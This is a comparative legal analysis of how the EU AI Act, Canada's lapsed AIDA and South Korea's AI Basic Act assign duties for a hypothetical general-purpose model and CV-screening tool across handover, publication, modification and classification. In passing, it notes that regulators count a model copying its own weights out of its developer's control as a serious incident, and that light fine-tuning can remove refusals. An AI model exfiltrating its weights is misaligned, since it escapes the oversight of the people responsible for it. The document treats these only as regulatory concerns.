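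The ministry wanted the rule to apply even where the bill did not cover an earlier stage, as with the university researcher's model. The test is objective, so an employer that received the assistant without a manual could not have avoided the duty by failing to ask questions. The developer would still have breached its own duties.

An employer can fix only some of the developer's omissions. Suppose Model A's developer never tested the assistant for bias, wrote no manual, and gave recruiters no way to override a ranking. The employer can run a bias test on its own applicants and write a manual, but it can't add an override button to software it can't edit. Under Section 10, a high-impact system also meets its requirements only if the model inside it has had measures for its training data and against biased output. An employer can't establish such measures after the fact for a model trained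 on 15 trillion tokens.

If the operator cannot do the missing work, it has to persuade the developer to do it or stop using the system. After an audit, the minister could have ordered the operator to stop if compliance was impossible. This is hard on a small employer that bought the assistant in good faith, but without this requirement, a developer could skip the tests and its customers could lawfully run the untested system. Employers can protect themselves by checking the documents before they buy. The bill's weakness is that it did not require the developer to help an operator that was trying to repair the developer's omissions.

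### Canada's voluntary code

Although AIDA lapsed, Canadian companies can still follow the voluntary code of September 2023, which divides its measures between developers and "managers", its term for operators. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists 18 measures for generative systems available to the public. Twelve apply only to developers, two only to managers, and four to both.

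Two of the measures link the duties of managers and developers after release. Managers monitor the system for harmful uses or effects and, if they find any, inform the developer, restrict the system's use, or both. Developers keep a database of reported incidents and provide updates. ISED's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* gives the example of a system that provides inaccurate health advice. The manager may be able to fix this by adjusting its own safeguards. If it needs the developer's help, it reports the incident, and the developer tracks it and updates the system as needed.

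The 2023 amendments had no such link, so the code handles incidents better than the bill would have. It is weaker on bias, because it leaves testing for biased output to developers before release, while section 11 would have made operators look for it too. ISED's *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems* partly makes up for this. It suggests that managers monitor performance across demographic groups, ask vendors for bias test results, and adopt a policy on when to switch a system off and how to decommission it. According to the guide, managers cannot fix every problem in a model, but they are well placed to deal with risks from operational choices because they are close to how the system is used.

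The code works only if both companies follow it. Its 46 listed signatories include Cohere and IBM, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A Canadian company could sign the code and report every incident to a developer that has made no commitments under it.

### What an EU developer still owes after a handover

Under the EU AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems, a developer keeps most of its duties when another company runs its system. Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act contains four that matter most after a handover:

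- *Record keeping (Article 18).* The developer keeps its technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after it places the system on the market or puts it into service.
- *Post-market monitoring (Article 72).* It collects and reviews experience from the system's use, to find out whether it needs to correct anything.
- *Corrective action (Article 20).* If it has reason to think that the system breaks the rules, it must immediately bring the system into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and inform deployers where applicable. If the system presents a risk, the developer must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.
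- *Incident reports (Article 73).* It reports serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them.

The ten years run from release, so the documentation may no longer exist if an employer is still using the assistant in year 11. Article 20 has no such time limit.

As a deployer, the employer has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and make sure the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The employer must monitor the system and, if following the instructions may create a risk, suspend its use and inform the developer or distributor, as well as the market surveillance authority (the national body that supervises such products).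 It must report a serious incident first to the developer, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the assistant rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin, that may be a serious incident even though nobody is physically hurt. Under Canada's bill, discovering this would not by itself have required the employer to stop using the assistant or report the problem.

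A handover still weakens the developer's monitoring, because the logs move from the developer's computers to the employer's. Article 26 requires the employer to tell the developer about risks and serious incidents, and to pass on information "where relevant", but does not require it to send the logs. The developer can ask for regular reports in the sales contract. Without them, it may learn about a problem only once it is serious.

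### Duties over a model's life

The EU's rules for models are separate from those for systems, so the developer of a general-purpose model has duties even if it never builds a product. Under the European Commission's guidelines, these duties last for the model's whole lifecycle, which begins with the main training run and covers development, availability on the market and use.

Under Article 53, the developer must keep the technical documentation and the information for downstream companies up to date throughout the model's lifecycle, and keep applying its copyright policy. Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must continuously assess and reduce that risk. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. Publishing Model A's weights would be a key decision. The developer must also report serious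 incidents, which the Commission considers to include the theft of the weights and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control.

The guidelines do not explain when a lifecycle ends. If use by anyone counts, the lifecycle of a published model could last as long as anyone has a copy. Updating documentation for that long would be tedious but possible, whereas a developer could not continuously reduce the risks of copies it cannot reach. The Commission should therefore define an end point, or at least specify what it expects once a developer has lost control.

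The EU has a backstop similar to Canada's. Suppose a developer outside the EU supplies a model to another company outside the EU market, which builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. The Commission treats the model as being on the EU market and the original developer as responsible for it. But if the developer has clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU, the company that built the product is treated as the model's provider. It then has to document training it never saw, much like a Canadian operator making up for a developer's omissions. The EU rule is easier to defend because the company used the model despite an explicit exclusion.

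### Published weights and the open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts the developers of some openly released models from three duties. They do not have to prepare the technical documentation for the authorities or the information for downstream companies, and a developer based outside the EU does not need a representative there. To qualify, a model must meet three conditions:

1. Its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it.
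2. The developer does not charge for any of this.
3. The weights and information about the model's architecture and use are public.

A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires extra permission once a product has more than a certain number of users. The Commission does allow proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The Commission also considers a developer to be making money from a model if it offers the model only on its own website, with advertisements, or if it demands users' personal data in return for access, unless it uses the data strictly for security. Optional paid services are acceptable, so a company could publish a model's weights and still sell access through a programming interface.

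The justifications for the exemption are that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing the weights and related information already gives outsiders much of the transparency the documents are meant to provide. But published weights reveal little about the training data, so the developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

A model with systemic risk does not qualify. Neither justification makes a very capable model less dangerous, and publication makes some dangers harder to control, because users can remove the safety tuning and the developer cannot recall the copies. Model A is in the stricter class, so its developer keeps every duty under Articles 53 and 55 after publishing the weights. If the Commission accepted that Model A did not belong in the class, publication under a suitable licence would remove the three duties.

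The Act has a separate exemption for open-source *systems*, but it does not cover high-risk systems or those with transparency duties under Article 50, such as chat assistants. Publishing the whole CV-screening assistant as open source would therefore not exempt its developer from the rules for systems.

When a developer publishes only the weights, more of the responsibility moves to whoever builds on them. An employer that downloads Model A and builds its own CV-screening tool becomes the developer of a high-risk system as well as its deployer, even if it does not change the model. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from its requirement for a written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Read literally, the article requires Model A's developer to have an agreement with everyone who downloads the weights for a high-risk system, although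 it may not know who they are. A licence with an annex of technical information might be enough, but the developer could hardly promise individual help to thousands of unknown users.

In Canada, the 2023 amendments would have covered published weights only if the developer offered them "for incorporation into a high-impact system" in the course of trade. A company that published Model A for general use could have argued that it did not intend the model for such a system. The employer that built a CV-screening tool from the model would then have had to rely on the backstop and face its difficulties over training data.

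### South Korea: relying on the developer's work

South Korea's AI Basic Act distinguishes businesses that develop and supply AI from businesses that use a developer's AI to offer their own products or services. Both are "AI business operators", and many of the Act's duties, including the measures for high-impact AI, apply to both. Without a further rule, the developer and the business using its AI would each have to prepare a risk management plan for the same product.

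The Enforcement Decree reduces this duplication. A business using a developer's AI can rely on the developer's compliance if the developer has carried out the high-impact measures and the business makes no significant change to the system's functions. Canada's backstop applies when the developer has not done its work. A complete law would have both rules, because an operator needs to know when it can rely on the developer and when it must act itself.

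It makes sense for a business using the AI to rely on the developer to explain how it reaches its results, since the developer knows most about that. Relying on the developer for human oversight makes less sense. Model A's developer can explain how a recruiter should check a ranking, but it cannot see whether the recruiter does so. The business should therefore supervise its own staff, even where it may rely on the developer's plans.

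The definition of a using business may also leave out employers. A recruitment agency that offers candidate screening based on Model A provides a service with it, but a manufacturer that screens its own applicants with a purchased tool may be only a user. The Act does not impose its main duties on users.

### Withdrawn models and closed companies

The EU AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system and recalling it. A *withdrawal* stops a system in the supply chain from reaching more customers, while a *recall* gets existing copies returned, taken out of service or disabled. If Model A's developer withdraws the assistant because of a dangerous fault but leaves it running at 300 employers, the developer has probably not done enough to comply with Article 20.

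A developer can also withdraw a lawful product because it is old or unprofitable. The AI Act does not require the developer to keep selling it or to give customers notice, so whether it must do either can depend on its contracts with them. The developer must still keep records and correct faults for copies that remain in use. Canada's bill would have left the developer with few duties beyond keeping records, while the employer would have had to continue managing the risks.

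Withdrawal can also destroy evidence. Article 18 requires the developer to keep certain documents, but not the model. If the developer deletes the weights and a rejected applicant complains two years later, the authority can read the old test reports but cannot test the assistant on that person's CV. Developers of high-risk systems should keep a working copy for at least as long as applicants can bring claims.

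Who holds the developer's duties after a sale depends on what the buyer acquires. If the buyer acquires the company's shares, the company remains the same legal person and keeps its duties. If it acquires only the weights, the software and the customer list, the seller remains the developer of the assistants it has already sold, although the engineers who could correct them may now work for the buyer. Once the buyer sells the assistant under its own name, it has duties too. Articles 18 and 20 do not transfer the old duties to the buyer, so the sale contract should specify who will support existing customers.

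Canada's bill would have left a similar gap. It assigned the duties before release to whoever first made a system available, so a buyer that continued to sell the same assistant would not have had to repeat the assessments. The buyer would have had to supply the manual and maintain an accountability framework.

Under the EU AI Act, each member state must decide how the documentation stays available to the authorities if a developer or its representative goes bankrupt or ceases its activity before the ten-year retention period ends. If a deployer cannot reach the developer after a serious incident, the deployer must report it to the authorities itself under Article 73, which applies with the necessary changes.

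When a developer outside the EU no longer runs its system, other companies may still have duties. The developer's representative keeps the documentation for ten years, and an importer keeps a copy of the instructions for the same period. A distributor that learns of a fault must correct, withdraw or recall the system, or make sure that somebody else does. It can take a faulty assistant off the market, but it probably cannot retrain a model with 200 billion parameters. An employer that bought directly from a small EU company may have no other company to contact about a fault.

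### Model A before and after each change

The table compares the EU rules with Canada's bill. "Running duties" are those under sections 8.2 and 11.

| Situation | EU: developer | EU: employer | Canada's bill: developer | Canada's bill: employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: developer hosts the assistant | All duties for the model and the high-risk system | Deployer duties | Release duties and running duties | Running duties if it also manages operations |
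| Handover | The same, except for logs it no longer controls | Deployer duties, now including the logs | Records, manual and accountability framework | Running duties and the backstop |
| Publication of the weights | Model duties; none for systems that others build | Duties of a system developer and a deployer | Duties for a model if offered for high-impact systems | Running duties and the backstop |
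| Withdrawal, with the employer keeping a copy | Records, monitoring and correction; model duties probably continue | As after a handover | Records | Running duties and the backstop |
| Sale of the whole company | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Closure | Nobody left to perform them; states keep the file available | Deployer duties; reports incidents itself | Nobody left to perform them | Running duties and the backstop |

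Handing the assistant over to an employer changes the parties' duties more under Canada's bill than under EU law. In the EU, an employer that uses the assistant under its own authority is a deployer even while the developer hosts it. In Canada's bill, the duties for running a system depended on who managed its operations. The companion document explains this as supervising the system in use, including starting and stopping it, monitoring its output and adjusting its settings. The developer does most of this when it hosts the assistant.

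### Seeing the use and repairing the model

Developers argue that they cannot answer for uses they do not see. They cannot see how published weights are used, and they could monitor every use of a licensed copy only by collecting their customers' data, including thousands of applicants' CVs. An employer that operates a hiring assistant may notice that it selects fewer applicants from one group, but the employer cannot tell whether the cause is the model, the job advert or the pool of applicants. If the model is at fault, the employer cannot retrain it.

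The developers' argument justifies exempting them from constant monitoring, but not from receiving reports and correcting faults, because a developer can correct a fault that a customer has found without having watched the customer's recruiters. Canada's amendments went too far by exempting developers from both. The voluntary code and the EU's rules for high-risk systems divide the work more sensibly, because the operator monitors the system and can stop using it, while the developer investigates and fixes faults.

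Reports that prove little individually can be useful when combined. In the earlier bias test, 100 applicants in each group were too few to show a difference. If 20 employers get that same result and the developer combines their figures, the 2,000 applicants in each group are enough for clear evidence of a gap. The employers would have to be recruiting for similar jobs, and they should send totals instead of personal records, especially for sensitive characteristics. None of these laws clearly requires an operator to send inconclusive figures, so a developer that wants to find such problems has to ask for the figures in its contracts.

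An employer also needs a remedy if the developer ignores its reports. The AI Act lets companies that build systems on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. An employer that only runs a finished system does not have this right. It can complain to the system's seller or to a national authority, but this adds a step before anyone examines the model.

In three cases, the texts leave nobody able to solve the problem:

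- *Private copies of published weights.* The Commission can require the developer to recall a model from the market, but this does not delete copies on people's own computers. People who use a system only privately are not deployers, so they have no duty to install a corrected version.
- *A closed developer with no successor.* The employer must suspend a dangerous assistant and report serious incidents, but nobody has both the duty and the means to repair the model. The assistant has to stay off.
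- *A system built on a closed developer's model.* The company that built the system still has to correct it. If the fault is in the model, it may be able to add a filter, but otherwise it has to replace the model or take its product off the market.

Switching a system off prevents further harm, and losing a CV-screening system is manageable because people can read CVs. Losing an assistant is much worse for a hospital that has reorganised its emergency department around it. Such customers should agree in advance that the developer will deposit the weights, code and documentation with a third party, which would release them if the developer closed. Another company could then at least try to repair the model.

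## Deciding who is responsible after a model is modified

A company might change Model A by repairing it after its developer has closed, retraining it on Estonian CVs, or building it into a hiring tool. In each case, the company may take on duties that used to belong to the original developer. EU law has separate rules for changes to a system and changes to the model inside it. Canada's bill had rules only for changed systems, and those rules depended on risk.

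### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

A company can become a "provider" under the EU AI Act without developing anything. Under Article 25, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, any third party, including a deployer, an importer or a distributor, counts as a high-risk system's provider in three situations:

- *Rebranding.* It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
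- *Substantial modification.* It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- *New purpose.* It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose assistant, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A recruitment agency that sells the CV-screening assistant under its own name becomes its provider, even if it makes no technical changes and cannot edit the software. The Act lets the companies allocate the duties differently by contract in cases of rebranding, but not in the other two situations.

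A modification is substantial if the developer did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose that the developer assessed. The modified system then needs a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) cites EU product guidance under which a company need not repeat tests on parts that the change does not affect. CERRE is a think tank, and Apple, Microsoft and other companies supported or contributed to the series that includes this paper.

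One of the paper's examples is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department starts using the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. These changes are probably substantial. CERRE considers four smaller changes harder to judge:

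- using the system for every job the retailer advertises
- retraining it on the past twelve months of applications, which may shift results between demographic groups
- changing the scoring weights and lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings
- an update in which the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system

Who is responsible depends partly on the vendor's original assessment, because a change that the vendor foresaw and assessed is not substantial. If the vendor tested shortlists of 5% to 30% of applicants, a retailer that shortlists 20% has not made a substantial change, but one that shortlists 60% may have. A vendor that assesses a wide range of settings does more work and leaves less for its customers.

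It is easier to foresee a change to a model than to predict its effects. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, doubt that developers will soon have techniques for limiting in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. For example, a vendor can predict that employers will retrain its system every year, but not whether the retrained system will treat men and women equally. The vendor's assessment should therefore require a bias test after each retraining and set a limit on the measured bias. A result beyond that limit would count as an unforeseen change.

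If Model A's developer updates the model behind its programming interface, every hiring tool that uses the model may suddenly change. Read literally, Article 25 could make the developer, as a third party, the provider of each tool whose compliance the update affects. It seems fairer to hold the tool's vendor responsible, since it chose a model that someone else could change. Vendors can avoid the problem with a contract that lets them keep the old version until they have tested the new one.

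Looking at one system at a time can also miss a risk. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software that estimates patients' surgical risk, and a second vendor's system uses the estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. An update makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The first vendor had planned for the update, so it is not a substantial modification. But nobody has tested the alarm system with the new estimates, and it may now perform worse even though it hasn't changed. The hospital is probably the only organisation that can test the two systems together.

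CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rules, so that fear of a new assessment does not deter companies from improving their systems. It also suggests that the authorities consider periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. Such checks would be worthwhile for hiring tools, which vendors and employers may adjust dozens of times a year.

### Giving a general-purpose assistant a new purpose

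A company can take on a provider's duties without changing any of a model's parameters. It can do so by giving a general-purpose assistant a high-risk purpose, for example by writing a program that sends the assistant CVs and a job description and instructs it to return a ranked shortlist.

Responsibility is less clear when an employer gives all its staff a general assistant and some recruiters use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary customers into providers. A sensible test would be whether the employer has adopted the use. An employer that tells its recruiters to rank candidates with the assistant has given it a new purpose, but a single recruiter who ranks candidates with it against company policy has not. An employer that knows about the practice and lets it continue should count as having adopted it.

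The rule does not fit AI agents well. An agent told to fill a vacancy might rank the applicants on its own, although neither its developer nor the employer chose that purpose. CERRE asks for guidance on who would then be responsible.

The original developer's marketing also affects who becomes the provider. If Model A's developer markets its assistant so broadly that the Commission already treats it as high-risk, an employer that uses it to screen CVs does not change that classification, and the developer remains the provider. But the employer becomes the provider if the developer has consistently excluded high-risk uses.

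### What the first provider still owes

Once another company becomes the provider, the original developer stops being the provider of that specific system. It keeps its duties for copies that nobody has changed. It must also cooperate closely with the new provider. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), specifies three kinds of help that this includes where relevant:

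- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

If the chat assistant invents qualifications in 6% of its summaries of Estonian CVs, its developer would have to tell a new provider.

The developer does not have to provide this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores the restriction must prepare the full documentation for a high-risk system without the developer's help. This is fair to the developer but risky for job applicants, because the employer assessing the system knows less about it than the developer does. An employer that cannot complete the assessment must not use the system for hiring, so the applicants' protection depends on the authorities enforcing that rule.

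The exception is badly drafted because, read literally, it makes the whole paragraph inapplicable, including the sentence that ends the original developer's status as provider. The developer would then remain responsible for a use it had forbidden. The legislators evidently meant to remove only the duty to cooperate, which is the only duty the exception mentions. The exception also seems to fit only a new purpose. A developer that already sells a high-risk hiring tool can hardly forbid customers to turn it into a high-risk system, so it must help a company that rebrands or modifies the tool.

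CERRE identifies other uncertainties. The Act does not make clear where the restriction must appear or whether technical safeguards must support it. A company that modifies a system does not appear to have a direct duty to tell the original developer. The Act separately requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. This requirement has no matching exception, so a developer that has ruled out high-risk use might still have to help as a supplier. In practice, the developer can refuse to sign, and the new provider would have to find another model.

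The European Commission wrote in its May 2026 draft on high-risk classification that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that would cover all three situations in more detail. In June, CERRE still described them as forthcoming. The high-risk duties for hiring tools begin in December 2027, so companies need the guidelines well before then to write their contracts.

### The one-third rule for modified models

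Article 25 of the AI Act concerns systems, and the Act does not specify when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

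The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A model with 200 billion parameters takes ten times as much compute to train on a trillion tokens as one with 20 billion. A fixed threshold would therefore cover small changes to large models but miss big changes to small ones.

Model A's training compute, estimated from its parameters and tokens, is 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The line is therefore:

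**1.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

A company that trains all of Model A's parameters reaches this threshold after 5 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tunes the model with 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 170 billion tokens, uses a thirtieth of that amount and does not become the model's provider. If it had used the same compute to train a language model from scratch, that would be enough to make the model general-purpose under the Commission's 10²³ FLOP criterion.

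The company may not know the original compute and may be unable to estimate it. The Commission then replaces the line with a third of the relevant legal or indicative threshold:

| Original model | Threshold for the class | Replacement line |
|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Other general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The fine-tune of Model A is below this line too. But the replacement is usually stricter than the ordinary rule, because most models in each class used more compute than the class threshold. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and outside the systemic-risk class, the ordinary line is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 90 times the replacement. A company can therefore become a provider because the original developer did not disclose the model's training compute. Customers don't receive that figure through the Code of Practice's form,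 so they should ask the developer whether their planned fine-tune would cross the ordinary line, which the developer can answer without revealing the figure.

The Commission recognises that few modifications are likely to meet the criterion now and calls it primarily forward-looking. It can also be unclear who modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through a programming interface, because the customer supplies the data while the developer keeps the weights. The Commission decides this case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor. If Model A's developer runs the training and stores the modified model on its own servers, it has a weak case for calling its customer the modifier.

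### The new provider's limited duties

A company that becomes responsible for a model by modifying it needs to cover only the modification in its technical documentation and in the information it gives downstream companies. Its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it used for the modification. If it is based outside the EU, it may also need a representative there.

A company that crosses the threshold with a model like Model A has more duties, because the Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities. The company must notify the Commission and meet the duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification changes the systemic risk. The guidelines limit the documentation to the modification but do not set a similar limit for the systemic-risk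 duties. This makes sense because a company can't test the danger of its changes without testing the whole model.

### Light fine-tuning and weakened safeguards

The one-third rule is based on the assumption that large changes to a model require a lot of compute. This is reasonable for new knowledge and skills, but not for safeguards. Researchers have repeatedly found that a short fine-tune can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes even when the training examples are harmless. Fine-tuning Model A on 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would use about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/500,000 of the compute needed to reach the rule's threshold.

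Light training can also have unintended side effects. For example, Paraschou and colleagues found that other biases worsened after they trained models to avoid gender bias.

The Commission's underlying principle could cover a company that removes Model A's safeguards, because doing so may significantly change the model's systemic risk. The compute criterion for modifications is only indicative. But the guidelines describe no exceptions to it, although they do describe exceptions to the criterion for general-purpose models, so most companies will probably rely on the compute calculation alone.

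If a modification falls below the threshold, Model A's developer remains the model's only provider and must still assess systemic risk. The Commission's reasoning about unforeseeable changes implies that the developer should anticipate smaller ones. Before publishing the weights, it should therefore assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, and it should test how dangerous the model would be without them. This test requires few resources because the developer can remove the safeguards from its own copy.

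### Measuring changes in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two direct ways to compare a model's behaviour before and after a modification. Their study is part of the Joint Research Centre's 2025 collection, whose pool of experts also informed the Commission's guidelines.

*Capability profiles* use the four ability scores from the Centre's framework for measuring generality. Evaluators test both versions and add up the differences, ignoring whether each score rose or fell. In this invented example, the total for the fine-tune on personnel documents is 0.5:

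| Ability | Model A | After the fine-tune | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Comprehension and expression | 4.4 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Conceptualisation and learning | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 4.5 | 4.3 | 0.2 |

*Individual answers* show whether both versions respond in the same way to each question. The study uses a measure called CAPA, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

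**similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

For example, both versions of Model A might give the correct answer an average probability of 70% on questions with four options. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would agree on the correct answer 49% of the time and on the same wrong answer 3% of the time, or 52% in total. If the two versions agree 76% of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A score of 1 would mean they always agree with complete certainty.

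Capability profiles are the wrong choice for detecting changes to a model's safeguards. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer them because general-purpose models do a wide range of tasks and the profiles depend less on the choice of benchmark. But if a company removes Model A's refusals and leaves its abilities alone, the two profiles will be nearly identical. The researchers acknowledge that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities stay the same, and they leave a profile of tendencies for future work. Comparing individual answers could reveal the change if the questions included dangerous requests, but CAPA works best with multiple-choice questions, and nobody has tested its extension to other formats. Counting how often each version refuses would be more useful here.

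The study also considers substitutes that are easier to measure, including compute, cost and the amount and variety of data. None is reliable without experiments, because some fine-tuning methods achieve a similar effect with less compute, removing a skill is much easier than adding one, and storing parameters at lower precision changes a model without any training. The researchers therefore suggest applying each common modification method to several models at different strengths, measuring how the models' behaviour changes, and setting a threshold only if the substitute predicts that change. The Commission bases its one-third threshold on an expectation about significant changes and cites no such experiment.

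Pacchiardi and colleagues don't set a threshold either, because they regard that as a policy choice. The Commission can use their work to check its rule, but not yet to replace it.

### Canada's test for a changed system

Under the amendments to Canada's lapsed bill from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a changed system would have counted as a distinct system if the change met any one of several conditions, regardless of the amount of compute. Section 8.1 covered general-purpose systems and section 10.2 covered high-impact ones.

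| Effect of the change | General-purpose system (8.1) | High-impact system (10.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of harm or biased output could differ | Yes | Yes |
| Measures against those risks could be less effective | Yes | Yes |
| Public description is no longer accurate | Yes | No |
| Required measures for identifying AI-generated content could stop working | Yes | No |
| Other measures required by regulation could become unnecessary | Yes | No |
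| Intended use could fall in a different class or subclass | No | Yes |

A modified model that counted as a distinct system would have had to meet the requirements for a first release. The ministry wanted whoever controlled the change to be responsible for compliance. An employer that modified its own copy without supplying it to anyone would probably have come under the fallback duty on operators, since nobody would have assessed the new system.

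A short fine-tune that weakened the chat assistant's refusals would clearly have met the test. A new web search tool or a change to the instructions the assistant receives with every request might also have met it, although neither alters the model. But the test applied only to systems, and the amendments had no equivalent for a company that modified Model A's weights and supplied the model alone.

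The wording was also very broad, because a change counted if the risks "could" be different, even if they became smaller. If a developer corrected an assistant's bias against women, the risks of biased output would have changed, and the corrected assistant would have been a new system. As a general-purpose system, it would also have needed another third-party assessment, which might have discouraged the developer from making the correction. According to the ministry's guide, the provisions are meant for changes substantial enough to affect how a system meets its obligations, but the legal text sets no such minimum.

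### Choosing between the tests

The EU's one-third rule is much easier to apply. A company can do the calculation before it starts training, and an authority can check it afterwards. Canada's test reflects risk better, because it covers changes that weaken safeguards using little compute and changes that involve no training. But to apply it, a company has to test the system before and after the change and judge whether any difference matters.

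| Change to Model A's assistant | Compute | EU rule for the model | Canada's test for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 6 trillion more tokens | 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | New provider | New system if risks could differ |
| Fine-tuning on personnel documents | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Below the line | New system if risks could differ |
| Short fine-tune that removes refusals | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Below the line | New system |
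| Short fine-tune that reduces bias | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Below the line | New system, read literally |
| New search tool | No training | No change to the model | New system if safeguards could weaken |

Article 25 covers part of the gap in the EU, because a company that builds a hiring tool on a lightly modified Model A is the provider of a high-risk system, however little compute it used. But a company that publishes a version of the model without safeguards, and without stating a purpose for it, may have no obligations under either set of rules.

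The Commission could close this gap by keeping the one-third threshold and adding a second criterion for companies that distribute modified versions of models with systemic risk. These companies would run a short set of safety tests on the original and modified models, and would become providers if the modified model gave dangerous answers clearly more often. Canada's test would also have been more workable if it had covered only changes that increased the risks. People who publish modified models anonymously would probably ignore the tests, but established companies would have a reason to check their models before release.

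## Checking and contesting a classification

The developer is the first to answer every classification question, including whether its assistant has a high-risk use, how much compute it used for training, and whether a new feature changes the classification. Because a lower class means less work for the developer, someone else needs to be able to check its answers. Gasiola and colleagues extend their warning about "risk hacking" to classification, arguing that companies that choose how to measure risk may put their systems in too low a class. Their argument is based on incentives rather than a review of real classifications.

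### Self-assessment in the three laws

In the EU, national authorities can ask to see the assessment a developer recorded when claiming an Article 6(3) exception. The public can usually see only the system's entry in the EU database. The July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, deleted the entry's short summary of why the system is not high-risk and its list of member states where the developer offers the system. The entry still names the exception.

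The legislators reasoned that exempt systems pose no significant risk, so a long entry would be disproportionate. But the register exists partly so that outsiders can question whether a system deserves its exemption. A rejected job applicant can now find out that a developer says its tool performs a "narrow procedural task", but not why. The developer saves little work, because it still has to write the full assessment.

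Registration applies only when a developer accepts that its system has a listed use and then claims an exception. If Model A's developer concludes that its chat assistant has no listed use, it registers nothing, and an authority has to discover any mistake through an advertisement or a complaint. Under Article 80 of the Act, an authority with sufficient reason to doubt a claimed exception evaluates the system and can order the developer to comply. It can also fine a developer that misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. These registration and enforcement rules will matter from December 2027.

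Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, a company must assess whether its system is high-impact and document the result before deployment, according to Eichen, writing for a privacy professionals' association. A company that is unsure can first ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the system's status. The ministry's answer is administrative guidance and does not bind a court, so a company with a favourable answer could still lose a lawsuit brought by a job applicant. However, the answer would be good evidence that the company had acted in good faith.

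Under the Korean guidelines, human review can also affect whether a system is classified as high-impact, whereas the European Commission disregards it at this stage. In many sectors, a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision. If the review is only a formality, the system is more likely to be high-impact. A company that relies on human review therefore needs evidence of it. If recruiters accept 995 of 1,000 rankings and spend ten seconds on each, those figures suggest that they aren't really making the decisions, even if the company has documented that they are.

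Canada's original 2022 bill required those responsible for a system to assess whether it was high-impact and to record their reasons. The 2023 amendments would have let the regulator demand such an assessment and respond with its own reasons. That would have helped in cases the EU register misses, because the regulator could have demanded an assessment without waiting for the company to admit that its system came close to a listed use. The regulator's reasons would also have given the company something specific to dispute.

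### Who supervises Model A and its products

The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The July amendment gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose developer also built the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the company that did. The AI Office also supervises AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines.

| Product or activity | Supervisor in the EU |
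|---|---|
| Model A | AI Office |
| The developer's own chat assistant | AI Office |
| An employer's use of that assistant | National authority |
| Another company's CV-screening tool built on Model A | National authority |
| The developer's own system for running a power grid | National authority, because of an exception for critical infrastructure |

Other exceptions cover regulated products, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

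The practical advantage of the new division is that one office can now compare what Model A's developer says about recruitment in its model documentation with what it tells customers. The disadvantage is that the Commission both writes the guidelines on classification and applies them to these systems. If the AI Office treats an assistant for "any office task" as high-risk, the developer will have to go to court to find out whether the Commission has read the Act correctly.

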